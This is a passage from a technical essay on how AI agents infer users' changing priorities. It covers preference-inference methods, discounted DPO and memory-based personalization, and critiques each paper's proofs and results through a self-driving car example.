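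These experiments test very little of what noticing a change requires. The robot can see the user's mood perfectly, and only its own actions can upset the user, so it never has to decide whether a reaction is a false alarm. The user's concerns also stay the same throughout, so the robot only has to discover an unknown preference, which is easier than noticing that a known one has changed. Its method also seems unsuited to changes, because an apology can add a priority but never remove one. For example, a car that had once apologised for a rough ride would keep protecting the passenger's comfort even on an urgent trip to the hospital.

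### Misread reactions and late corrections

Real reactions would be much noisier. Suppose the car's camera recognises 70% of the commuter's objections and wrongly reports one on 20% of trips where there is none. It then reports an objection on 25% of ordinary trips and on 60% of trips after a change. Three reports in a row raise the probability of a change to only 12%, compared with 84% for three real objections. Seven reports in a row raise it to 82%.

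Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats each report as independent evidence. If the passenger has a toothache all week, ten frowns are hardly better evidence than one. The robot in the living room had a related problem in layout A. Harland and colleagues suspect that its accuracy was low there partly because the table and the cat were close together. They suggest checking an apology with the user, and taking into account occasions when the same thing happened and the user didn't mind.

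An apology can help check whether the agent has understood the user's priorities, because it reveals what the agent believes. If a self-driving car says "You seemed to be in a hurry, so I drove faster", the passenger can correct it immediately. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research and lists this exchange of information among an apology's main functions, along with emotional support and upholding standards of behaviour. It also distinguishes *reform*, a commitment to do better, from *repair*, which makes up for the harm. The evidence that apologies restore trust is mixed. In one of the reviewed studies, an apology made a robot likeable again but did much less to restore people's impression of its intelligence.

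Changing the car's behavior or trying to repair the harm afterward cannot help a passenger who has already reached the hospital too late. Harland and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 proposal that the agent must misbehave before it receives the signal it needs, and that its correction will always be "one step behind". They argue that some correction after the fact is unavoidable, and work on language-model assistants offers a proof of this claim. They recommend combining correction with prediction so that the agent needs correction less often. The car should therefore use the commuter's reactions mainly to adjust its ordinary driving, where a bad trip lowers utility by a few points and the next one can be better. If an error could do lasting harm, the car should look for an easily obtained signal before it acts, such as a change of destination to a hospital, and ask the passenger if it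 is still unsure.

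## Inferring the new priorities from behaviour and outcomes

A car that has detected a change in its passenger's priorities still needs the new weights before it can choose a policy. If the passenger doesn't state them, the car can try to infer them from what the passenger does. Suppose the commuter takes the wheel and drives to the hospital, with a return of (9, 2). This *demonstration* shows roughly how much comfort the commuter will give up for speed. But people in self-driving cars rarely drive, so inferring the weights from the results of the car's own actions would be more convenient. Researchers have tried both methods, and learning from demonstrations has much better support.

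### Working backwards from a demonstration

A preference-conditioned policy turns weights into behaviour. Lu and colleagues train a second network to do the reverse. Their method, *dynamic weight-based preference inference* (DWPI), has these steps:

1. An agent learns to act well for many different weights.
2. It plays episodes with randomly drawn weights. The designer stores each set of weights with the total reward on each objective.
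3. The designer adds the cost of one or two unnecessary steps to 75% of the stored rewards. This imitates people who know what they want but not the quickest way to get it.
4. A small network learns to predict the weights from the rewards, with the squared error as its loss.
5. When a demonstration arrives, the network converts its rewards into weights in less than a second.

Earlier methods start with estimated weights, train an agent for them, compare its rewards with the demonstrator's, and adjust the weights. They have to repeat this for every new demonstration, whereas Lu and colleagues do all the training beforehand.

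The rewards can't determine the weights exactly, because every set of weights in a region leads to the same policy. A network trained with a squared-error loss minimizes that loss by predicting the average of the weights that could have produced the rewards. If the training weights were uniformly distributed, the car would estimate a speed weight of about 0.81 for anyone who drives like A, 0.48 for B and 0.17 for C. The average of a region always lies inside it, so the car would still choose the right policy for a commuter whose true speed weight was 0.9.

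The results in Deep Sea Treasure fit this explanation. In a version with ten treasures, the largest is the best choice when the treasure weight is between 0.51 and 1, and DWPI's estimate was 0.75. For the next largest, the range is 0.34 to 0.50, and the estimate was 0.42. All ten estimates fell in the correct range, with or without wasted steps in the demonstration. Going by the printed estimates, the two earlier methods got between seven and nine right.

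DWPI also did well in a task where an agent collects two items near a busy road. The task had five objectives, including speed, obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions, and every weight DWPI estimated was within 0.05 of the true one.

DWPI did worse when the agent gathered coloured items alongside another agent that sought only red ones. Three of the simulated users had weights of 0.30, 0.16 and 0.11 on collecting red items themselves. DWPI estimated 0.07, 0.09 and 0.09, so it could barely distinguish them. Its average error was still far below that of the earlier methods, and the mistake may matter little if the three users want similar behaviour. But an agent that relied on these estimates probably wouldn't detect a change from one of these users' preferences to another's.

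In all these tests the demonstrators were trained agents, not people. Lu and colleagues name human demonstrations as a goal for future work. People's mistakes are more varied than an extra step or two, so accuracy would probably be lower with human demonstrators.

DWPI also assumes that the weights stay the same throughout the demonstration. If the car averages an ordinary trip, (2, 9), with an emergency trip, (9, 2), it gets (5.5, 5.5). This is closest to policy B, so the car would probably infer a speed weight near 0.5, which the commuter never had. DWPI therefore needs a detector, or an announcement from the user, to separate the old behaviour from the new.

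### Combining a demonstration with a prior

*An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents *Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation* (PDOA), which uses the demonstrator's individual actions instead of the total rewards. PDOA is a form of prior-guided adaptation because it also uses a *prior*, the agent's probability distribution over the weights before seeing the demonstration.

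The agent first learns a preference-conditioned policy from recordings labelled with the preferences behind them. It then receives $M$ transitions from a demonstration. By Bayes' rule, the probability of weights $\mathbf{w}$ is proportional to

$$P(\mathbf{w}) \prod_{i=1}^{M} P(s_i \mid \mathbf{w})\; \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \mathbf{w})\; P(s'_i, \mathbf{r}_i \mid s_i, a_i, \mathbf{w})$$

The policy supplies the middle factor. The other two would require a model of the environment, so Lin and colleagues replace their logarithm with a score:

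$$\rho_i(\mathbf{w}) = -\delta\, \big\| \mathbf{Q}(s_i, a_i; \mathbf{w}) - \big(\mathbf{r}_i + \gamma \mathbf{V}(s'_i; \mathbf{w})\big) \big\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{Q}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are the agent's value estimates for an action and a state. (The paper prints $s_i$ instead of $s'_i$ in the last term, presumably by mistake.) The score is high when the estimates for $\mathbf{w}$ fit what happened. A high score suggests the agent saw similar transitions when it trained on those weights.

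PDOA then fits a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and standard deviations $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$, by minimising

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \mathbf{w}) + \rho_i(\mathbf{w})\big) + \frac{1}{M}\log P(\mathbf{w})\Big] - \frac{H}{M} + \eta\,(\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_1 - 1)^2$$

Each term has a different job:

- $\log \pi$ favours weights for which the trained policy would probably take the demonstrator's actions.
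- $\rho_i$ favours weights for which the demonstrated transitions look familiar.
- $\log P(\mathbf{w})$ is the prior, a Gaussian that Lin and colleagues fit to the preferences behind the recordings.
- $H$ is the entropy of the fitted distribution, which keeps it broad when there is little evidence.
- The last term keeps the entries of the mean close to a total of one.

After 1,000 gradient steps, the agent rescales the mean and gives it to the policy as the preference weights. The policy itself doesn't change, so a misleading demonstration can't damage what the agent has learned.

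Because the prior is divided by $M$, it matters less as the demonstration gets longer. Suppose 95% of the recorded trips had a speed weight of 0.3 and 5% had one of 0.9. A Gaussian fitted to these trips has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which makes 0.3 about 13,000 times as probable as 0.9, although the true ratio is 19. With the default of 128 transitions, the commuter's actions can outweigh this prior if they are on average 8% more probable under the emergency weights. With 16 transitions, they would have to be 81% more probable.

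### How well PDOA works

Lin and colleagues tested PDOA on five simulated robots with two objectives each, mostly speed and energy saving. The demonstrations came from trained expert policies, with target weights spaced 0.01 apart. PDOA achieved about the same average utility as the same kind of policies given the true weights, and its estimates followed those weights closely. Fine-tuning a copied policy on the same demonstrations worked much worse because the policy's behaviour hardly changed. PDOA performed better with more transitions, but 16 were enough for reasonable performance.

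The framework can also infer a safety limit that nobody states. It treats each limited cost as another objective and deliberately overestimates its weight when the evidence is thin:

$$b_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\, \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha))}{\alpha}$$

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The formula gives the average of the highest fraction α of plausible weights. With α = 0.7, the value used in the safety tests, it adds about half a standard deviation to the mean. This is sensible under uncertainty because driving a little too carefully usually does less harm than breaking a limit.

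In the safety tests, PDOA performed nearly as well as a method that received the limits directly, and it rarely exceeded those limits. But a second version of PDOA, built on a different policy learner, did poorly. That learner needs accurate predictions of the achievable returns, and the recordings contained many poor trajectories. Inferring preferences well therefore can't make up for a policy that responds badly to the preference weights it receives.

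Lin and colleagues warn that PDOA may not suit tasks that need rapid responses and frequent updates, because it takes gradient steps for each new demonstration. For the hospital trip, collecting the evidence might be a bigger problem. The 128 transitions used in the tests were a random sample from two complete episodes. A car that made ten decisions a second would record that many in 13 seconds, but the commuter would have to make two urgent trips to give it comparable evidence.

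### Priors with room for an emergency

A single Gaussian is a poor prior for a commuter with two distinct sets of priorities, because it gives the rarer set almost no probability. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses a mixture of Gaussians. Its method, CODuel, learns recurring patterns of preference from earlier users and adds one broad component for people unlike those users. As a new user chooses between pairs of options, CODuel gives more weight to the components that explain the choices so far.

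Suppose the car's prior puts 95% on the ordinary weights and 5% on the emergency weights. The car offers routes that correspond to A and C, and the commuter picks A. If people choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{utility}}$, the commuter has a 99.6% chance of picking A in an emergency and a 5.7% chance otherwise. One such choice raises the probability of an emergency from 5% to 48%, and a second raises it to 94%. With the single Gaussian, it would take four such choices before 0.9 became more probable than 0.3.

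CODuel also selects the pair of options to show. It will show a pair with higher regret now if the user's answer should reduce regret later in the session. That is reasonable over a long session but risky on an urgent trip. CODuel uses all of a user's choices in a session together, so a change in the user's preferences partway through would distort its estimate of them.

A prior fitted to past data can't help with a kind of emergency that the data doesn't contain. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) takes the prior from a language model instead. The model estimates a new user's trade-offs in familiar terms, such as the value of their time. The system converts these estimates into a prior and refines it as the user makes choices. On seven datasets, predictions made before the user had made any choices were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than with an uninformed prior. AutoElicit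 is an earlier way of obtaining priors from language models. The new method did better than AutoElicit on three datasets and worse on one.

These tests involved new users, not existing users whose preferences had changed. But a sudden change makes the car's old observations unhelpful, so adapting to it is similar to adapting to a new user. Given that the destination was a hospital, a language model could probably increase the weight on travel time in the car's objective before the commuter had done anything.

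Earlier knowledge can also help an agent learn the policies themselves. *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses previous demonstrations to guide the agent's exploration, and the agent gradually improves on the poor ones. The method matches demonstrations to preferences using *corner weights*, the weights at which the best policy changes, such as speed weights of 1/3 and 5/8 for the car. This could help the car learn policy A faster, but it could not help the car discover that its passenger wants A.

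### Dynamic Preference Inference

Cao and colleagues estimate hidden, drifting weights without any demonstrations, choices or ratings. Their method, *Dynamic Preference Inference* (DPI), works as follows:

1. A recurrent network, which can combine information from several time steps, reads the last few states (three in most of the experiments). These can include the agent's remaining energy and time.
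2. The network outputs a Gaussian distribution over a vector $\mathbf{z}$ with one entry for each objective. The formula $w_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns any $\mathbf{z}$ into weights that are positive and sum to one.
3. The agent draws eight candidate weight vectors from this distribution.
4. For each candidate, it estimates the value vector $\mathbf{V}(s;\mathbf{w})$ it would achieve by acting on those weights. It keeps the candidate $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ with the highest $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}(s;\mathbf{w})$.
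5. A preference-conditioned policy chooses an action for $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$.
6. During training, the agent calculates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out on every objective. It combines these differences using $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, and PPO makes the better actions more likely.

The fourth step differs from the operator in envelope Q-learning, although Cao and colleagues describe it as "exactly the envelope operator". Envelope Q-learning evaluates every candidate with the user's weights, which stay fixed during the search, whereas DPI evaluates each candidate with the candidate's own weights. Suppose the car considers speed weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, for which the best achievable utilities are 6.9, 6.5 and 8.3. It selects the emergency weight of 0.9 because that gives the highest utility, even on an ordinary day when the user doesn't have that priority.

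This also creates a bias towards extreme priorities. The best achievable utility is a convex function of the weights, so its maximum is always at an extreme. For the car, the maximum is 9, which occurs when all the weight is on either speed or comfort.

### The evidence lower bound

To train the recurrent network, Cao and colleagues need a formula for how well the recent history $e$ supports each set of weights. They assume that

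$$p(e \mid \mathbf{z}) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ is the agent's estimated return and β sets how strongly the evidence counts. The prior for $\mathbf{z}$ is a standard Gaussian, which is centred on equal weights. Bayes' rule then defines a posterior, but calculating it exactly is impractical, so the network learns an approximation $q$ by maximising the *evidence lower bound*:

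$$\text{ELBO} = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z} \sim q}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}] - \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{I})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The log-probability of the evidence equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence between $q$ and the true posterior. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO is a lower bound on that log-probability, and raising it brings $q$ closer to the posterior. The first term of the ELBO favours weights that give the agent's returns a high utility, while the second keeps $q$ close to the prior.

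Cao and colleagues recognise that maximising this utility could make the weights oscillate or exploit temporary fluctuations. They therefore add two losses, where $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the network's prediction:

$$L_{\text{dir}} = 1 - \frac{\bar{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \mathbf{G}}{\|\bar{\mathbf{w}}\|\,\|\mathbf{G}\|} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{stab}} = \|\bar{\mathbf{w}} - \hat{\mathbf{w}}\|^2$$

The direction loss $L_{\text{dir}}$ is smallest when the weights are proportional to the returns. It is meant to discourage the agent from giving weight to objectives it cannot currently achieve. The consistency loss $L_{\text{stab}}$ pulls the network's prediction towards the candidate the agent selected.

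### Whose priorities does DPI infer?

Suppose the car has been driving with policy C, whose return is (2, 9). Weights of (0.1, 0.9) give this return a utility of 8.3, and weights of (0.9, 0.1) give it 2.7. With β = 1, the posterior makes the first set about 270 times as probable as the second, and it peaks at roughly (0.15, 0.85). If the car had been driving with A, the estimate would have been about (0.85, 0.15). The estimate therefore depends on the car's own driving, and is the same whether the commuter is going home or has just heard about an emergency.

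The two additional losses don't correct this. For a return of (2, 9), the direction loss pulls the estimate towards weights of about (0.18, 0.82), which makes it less extreme but still gives comfort the larger weight. The consistency loss moves the estimate towards weights the agent selected using its own evaluation. Both losses can make the weights steadier, but neither depends on what the commuter wants.

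Penalties lead to an even stranger result. In one of the test environments, a maze, running into a hazard has a negative reward. The ELBO rises when the network moves weight away from the objective with the largest penalty. If an agent kept running into hazards after they had become more common, maximising the ELBO would therefore push the network to put less weight on avoiding them. Cao and colleagues do show an episode in which the agent avoids hazards more after they become more common, but its policy can also see the hazards and may be responding to them directly.

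The underlying problem is that an outcome is evidence about a user's weights only if its probability depends on them. When the car chooses the actions, its return depends on those actions and on the road:

$$P(\mathbf{G} \mid \text{actions}, \mathbf{w}_{\text{user}}) = P(\mathbf{G} \mid \text{actions})$$

The probability is the same for every possible $\mathbf{w}_{\text{user}}$, so Bayes' rule leaves the car's beliefs about the user unchanged. Cao and colleagues present their likelihood as the agent's internal model. An agent may use such a model to choose its own aims, but it can't use the model to learn about somebody else from its own returns.

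### When outcomes are evidence about a user

Outcomes do carry evidence when the user has helped to choose them. If the commuter picks option $k$ from several, a standard model of the choice is

$$P(k \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}_j)}$$

The numerator looks like DPI's likelihood, but the denominator is needed to account for the rejected options. DPI assumes that this normalising term doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose the commuter chose B, which returns (6, 7), over A and C. The numerator alone is highest when comfort has all the weight, although a commuter who cared only about comfort would have picked C. With the denominator and β = 1, the probability that such a commuter picks B is only 12%. The probability peaks at 58% when the speed weight is about 0.48.

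PDOA avoids this mistake because its policy's action probabilities sum to one. Weights that make one action more likely must make others less likely, so the demonstrator's choice of action is evidence about their weights.

A user's reaction to an outcome is also evidence of their priorities, even if the agent chose the outcome alone. This is why the envelope agent of Yang and colleagues can recover hidden weights from scores. If a passenger rates a trip with C at 2.7 instead of 6.9, the car can infer a good deal about the passenger's priorities from that rating.

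Circumstances can also indicate a user's priorities. If passengers who are running late usually want more speed, having less time before an appointment is evidence of urgency. DPI's recurrent network could learn this connection because it reads recent states, which can include a deadline. But it would have to train on passengers' choices or reactions, whereas DPI trains it on the agent's returns.

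### What counted as success in the tests

Cao and colleagues tested DPI in three simulated environments. In Queue, an agent waits for food and can cut in line. It receives rewards for progress and meeting a deadline, and penalties for unfairness, waiting and using energy. A burst of arrivals, slower service or a loss of energy can interrupt the wait. In Maze, the agent must reach a goal, but the deadline may shorten by 30%, new hazards may appear or the energy cost of moving may double. The third environment has a running robot whose deadline, energy cost and reward for speed can change.

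Most of these events are more like the roadworks in the commuter's example than a change of mind, because they affect what the agent can achieve or what it loses by acting. The change to the robot's speed reward is a partial exception, since Cao and colleagues multiply the reward by 1.5 to represent greater pressure to perform. An agent can learn about this change from its rewards, but only because the designers have put the new priority into them.

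The measures of success don't follow changing preferences either. In Queue the agent succeeds if it gets food, and in Maze if it reaches the goal. Fairness is one of the objectives in Queue, but an agent that pushed past everyone to get food would still count as a success. The other main measure is the average return. For one comparison agent, Cao and colleagues describe the reward behind this measure as a weighted sum with fixed weights. DPI's weights change during an episode, but the standard for evaluating them is fixed, and there are no true weights to compare its estimates with.

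### Results against the baselines

The table shows averages over 200 test episodes for each of ten training runs. The agent with event-based weights receives a suitable set of weights for each kind of event. The dense oracle also receives the event signals and adjusts its weights continuously as time and energy run down.

| Agent | Queue: return | Queue: success | Maze: return | Maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
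| Random actions | −24.2 | 17.3% | −223.6 | 0.0% |
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10.1% | 16.2 | 1.1% |
| Event-based weights | −3.5 | 25.1% | 10.4 | 0.0% |
| DPI | 10.3 | 40.0% | 30.2 | 59.0% |
| PPO trained on the return | 15.0 | 1.0% | 85.6 | 0.1% |
| PPO trained on success | −5.6 | 46.9% | −15.3 | 61.1% |
| Dense oracle | 14.4 | 49.3% | 40.3 | 62.9% |

DPI did much better than the agents with fixed or event-based weights. It also recovered quickly, earning higher rewards than the main baselines in the first eight steps after an event in Queue. But some of these baselines were weak. In Queue, random actions succeeded more often than the fixed-weight agent.

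The last three rows appear only in the paper's appendix, and they weaken its conclusions. The agent trained only on success had a higher success rate than DPI in both environments, without inferring any preferences, although the main text says that DPI outperforms even these agents on this measure. The appendix also describes DPI's return as comparable to that of the agent trained on the return, but in Maze it was only about a third as high.

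A better argument for DPI is that it did reasonably well on both measures, while neither of these single-purpose agents did well on both. But the comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, an ordinary agent trained on the return plus a bonus for success. If that agent also had access to the last few states, comparing it with DPI would show whether changing the weights helps at all.

On the running robot, DPI had a success rate of 81% and a return of 42.1, compared with 53% and 13.5 for an agent with event-based weights and 100% and 67.0 for the dense oracle. These figures contradict the main text's statement that DPI matches or surpasses the oracle baselines in this environment.

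In Cao and colleagues' ablations, most parts of the method seemed to help. Removing the KL term, the direction loss or the consistency loss lowered performance after an event. Replacing PPO with Q-learning lowered success in Maze from 59% to 43%. An agent that could see only one state did much worse, while the benefit of a longer history levelled off at around nine states.

The direction loss seems particularly important. Halving its strength reduced success in Queue from 40% to 30%, a much larger drop than the paper's claim of robustness suggests. The loss also trains the network to produce almost exactly the result that Cao and colleagues take as a sign that DPI's weights are meaningful, which is that the weights point in a similar direction to DPI's rewards, especially after an event. This makes the result less informative.

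### The best case for DPI

Cao and colleagues could reply that they never claimed to infer a user's wishes. Their agent is modelled on a person in a queue who starts out patient and decides, as hunger grows, that fairness matters less. An agent that sets its own priorities has reason to consider its prospects, because there is little point in pursuing something it can't achieve. On this reading, the weights are temporary aims that help the agent reach a fixed goal, and the tests measure the right thing.

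This reply is convincing for tasks that a user delegates completely. A passenger who says only "get me to the hospital by three" leaves the balance between speed and comfort to the car, and a car that gave more weight to speed as time ran out would be doing what the passenger asked. But on this account, DPI doesn't discover what the passenger wants. If the passenger has a back injury and would rather arrive late than be shaken about, DPI couldn't infer that from its returns.

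Much of the design could still work for a user if the likelihood were changed. The network could train on the probability of the commuter's choices and reactions instead of the utility of the car's returns. Using a short history would still discard old evidence, and the prior could come from past preferences, as in PDOA or CODuel.

The car would also have to stop selecting the weights that are easiest to satisfy. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability to the emergency weights and 95% to the ordinary ones. If it draws eight candidates, there is a 34% chance that at least one is the emergency set. DPI's rule would then choose that set, because it scores 8.3 and the ordinary set scores 6.9, and the car would drive with policy A. Averaging the weights instead gives a speed weight of 0.33, for which C is the best policy. After the commuter picks the fast route once, the average rises to 0.59, and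 the car should switch to B.

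## Language-model assistants whose users change their minds

Suppose the commuter also uses a language-model assistant, such as a chatbot, and has always liked detailed answers, but starts a busier job and now prefers brief ones. Unlike the car, the assistant usually has no separate reward for brevity whose weight someone could change. Its designers can retrain the model on newer preferences, or the assistant can keep notes about the commuter and read them before it answers.

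### How comparisons train an assistant

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, designers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The *Bradley-Terry model* is the two-option case of the standard choice model from the previous section. It gives each answer a hidden reward $r$, so people choose answer $a$ over answer $a'$ for prompt $x$ with probability

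$$P(a \succ a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

People choose each answer half the time if the rewards are equal, and choose the one with the higher reward 80% of the time if the rewards differ by 1.39.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the comparisons to train a model of $r$. It then uses reinforcement learning to increase the assistant's reward, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips both the reward model and reinforcement learning. The best policy for the RLHF objective satisfies $r(x,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, so DPO can fit the assistant directly to the comparisons.

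Both methods assume that $r$ never changes. If the commuter chose detailed answers in January and brief ones in June, they can fit both choices only by assuming a weak preference and a lot of randomness. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the change then looks like errors in the data, and that old comparisons count as much as new ones.

### Discounting old comparisons

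Son and colleagues let the reward depend on time and propose *non-stationary direct preference optimisation* (NS-DPO). It needs the date of every comparison and adds one factor to the DPO loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a'_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'_i \mid x_i)}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of comparison $i$, $T$ is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts older evidence. (Elsewhere γ discounts later rewards.) As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

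Suppose the commuter compares a brief answer with a detailed one ten times a month, and chooses the brief one twice a month for the first eight months and eight times a month for the last two. For a single pair of answers, the loss is lowest when the estimated probability of choosing the brief one equals its weighted share of the choices. Without a discount, that share is 32%. With γ = 0.5 per month, the last two months have a total weight of 1.5 and the first eight about 0.5, so the estimate is 65%.

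If the user's preferences have not changed, discounting just makes the estimate noisier, because comparisons with weights $w_i$ carry about as much information as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ equally weighted ones. The last column of the table shows the estimate's standard error if brief answers had won 20% of the time throughout.

| γ per month | Estimate after the change (truth: 80%) | Equivalent number of comparisons | Standard error with no change |
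|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 32% | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 0.7 | 51% | 54 | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 65% | 30 | 7.3 points |
| 0.3 | 75% | 19 | 9.3 points |

Choosing γ is similar to trading off detection delay against false alarms, but the estimate doesn't have to be accurate. The discount mainly has to move it to the right side of 50%, because DPO greatly exaggerates small preferences when τ = 0.1, the value used in the language-model experiments. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, an estimated 32% preference for brief answers leads to a brief answer less than once in 1,000 times, and an estimated 65% preference leads to one more than 99% of the time.

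### The guarantee for NS-DPO

Son and colleagues prove a bound on the trained assistant's regret, which they measure per answer at the present time instead of summing it over time. With $n$ comparisons, $d$ features and a total change in preferences of at most $B$, the regret is at most of order

$$d\, B^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4} \qquad \text{if } \gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Preferences can change suddenly or gradually, as long as the total stays within $B$. The proof also requires that the designer knows $B$, that every period contains enough comparisons, and that the reference model's answers are varied enough. It covers only policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features, so it doesn't apply to a fully trainable language model.

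The bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods with fixed rewards need only four times as much, because their rate is $n^{-1/2}$ according to the paper's own comparison. This contradicts the paper's conclusion, which describes its rate as matching that of stationary methods. The rate does match that of an earlier method for noisy preferences.

### Experiments with simulated drift

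Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on artificial data with eight features and 100 time steps. The preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually to a different set and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO was more accurate than DPO, and its accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. The formula from the theorem gives a γ of about 0.94 for this task, which is in that range. Training only on a window of recent comparisons eventually worked about as well, but took more training steps and was more sensitive to the size of the window.

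They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of drifting data. They measured how often the trained model ranked the preferred answer higher in new pairs, so random guessing would score 50%.

- In questions about global issues, the preferences moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignore time. Adding the date to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO made little difference.
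- In a set of general prompts, one reward model supplied the preferences before the change and another supplied them afterwards. NS-DPO did better by up to 20 percentage points when the change was recent and reversed most of the preferences. When it reversed no more than 70% of them, the two methods performed about equally.
- In a set of sensitive prompts, the preferences shifted from helpfulness to safety. NS-DPO was over ten points more accurate than DPO when the shift was gradual, and it also did better after sudden shifts.

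The third test gave NS-DPO an advantage that a real designer wouldn't have. For sudden changes, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, so that every comparison from before the change counted less than 1% as much as the newest ones. The first two tests are more realistic in this respect because they used γ = 0.95 throughout.

NS-DPO matched DPO when there was no drift, and Son and colleagues conclude that using it will not hurt performance even if the drift is too small to matter. That conclusion seems too general, because their data had about 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps, so a discount of 0.95 still left the equivalent of about 3,900. A designer with 100 comparisons from one commuter would be left with about 39, and the loss of accuracy would be easier to notice.

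All the changes in these tests were simulated. Discounting older comparisons also can't distinguish users changing their minds from a change in who supplies the comparisons. If most recent comparisons came from new users who like brief answers, NS-DPO would move the assistant towards brief answers for everyone, including users who still want detail. The trained assistant also stays fixed until it is retrained, so it can't adapt to a user who changes their mind in the meantime.

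### An assistant that keeps notes

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, leave the model unchanged and update a memory. Their framework, PAHF, stores short notes in ordinary language, separately for each user. For every request, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It searches the user's notes for the ones closest in meaning to the request and the situation.
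2. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question and stores the answer before acting.
3. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer it has received.
4. If the action was wrong, the user corrects it. A language model checks whether the correction contains personal information and condenses it into a note. If a similar note exists, the model rewrites it, and otherwise it adds a new one.

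In the paper's example, a robot asks Kate what her favourite drink is, and she says Coke. The next day she is sleepy, the robot brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day the robot brings tea, but Kate now wants coffee.

The first question deals with missing information, but it can't help on the third day because the robot has a relevant note and so doesn't ask. Liang and colleagues call this being "confidently wrong", and their main theoretical claim is that corrections are necessary to escape it.

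### One mistake per change

Their proposition concerns an agent that handles $T$ requests from a user whose preferences switch at most $K$ times. An agent that never uses feedback after acting makes a number of mistakes proportional to $T$, while one that updates its memory after its first mistake following each switch makes at most $K$ mistakes.

To prove the first part, Liang and colleagues consider a single switch that is equally likely to happen at any request. The old action is right before the switch and the new one is right afterwards, but the requests look the same throughout. An agent that ignores corrections therefore can't base its actions on when the switch happened. At request $t$, the old action is wrong with probability $t/T$ and the new one with probability $1 - t/T$. Even if the agent picks the safer action every time, its expected number of mistakes is

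$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min(t,\, T-t) \approx \frac{T}{4}$$

That is 25 mistakes in 100 requests and 250 in 1,000. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes only one in either case.

The second part follows almost directly from the strong assumption that, after a mistake, the user supplies a correction that reveals the right action and lets the agent act correctly until the next switch. If the user only indicates that the action was wrong, and three other actions are equally likely to be right, the agent makes two mistakes per switch on average. If the user reveals the right action but corrects only one mistake in five, the average is five. The total is still proportional to the number of switches, but a commuter who rarely complains would face many more mistakes than the proposition suggests.

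The first part also depends on the proof's assumption that the agent never asks about unambiguous requests, which are the only requests the proposition covers. But an agent could check on every tenth request whether its notes are still right. In 100 requests, it would ask ten questions and make at most nine mistakes after a single switch, without using any corrections. The agent needs some evidence from after the switch, but it can get that evidence by asking instead of by making a mistake.

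The proof also seems to conflict with the paper's definition of an ambiguous request, one where even the best guess has at least some fixed probability of being wrong. Halfway through the proof's example, the best guess is wrong half the time, so an agent that allowed for a possible change would regard the request as ambiguous and ask.

A second proposition covers requests that are ambiguous from the start, with preferences that don't change. If the agent never asks, its mistakes are proportional to the number of such requests. If it asks $k$ questions about a request, each with $m$ possible answers, the probability of a mistake on that request falls to at most $m^{-k}$, assuming the user answers truthfully and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly. With 40 ambiguous requests and one four-way question for each, the bound is ten mistakes. Two switches in preferences would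 add at most two more.

### How the note-keeping agent performed

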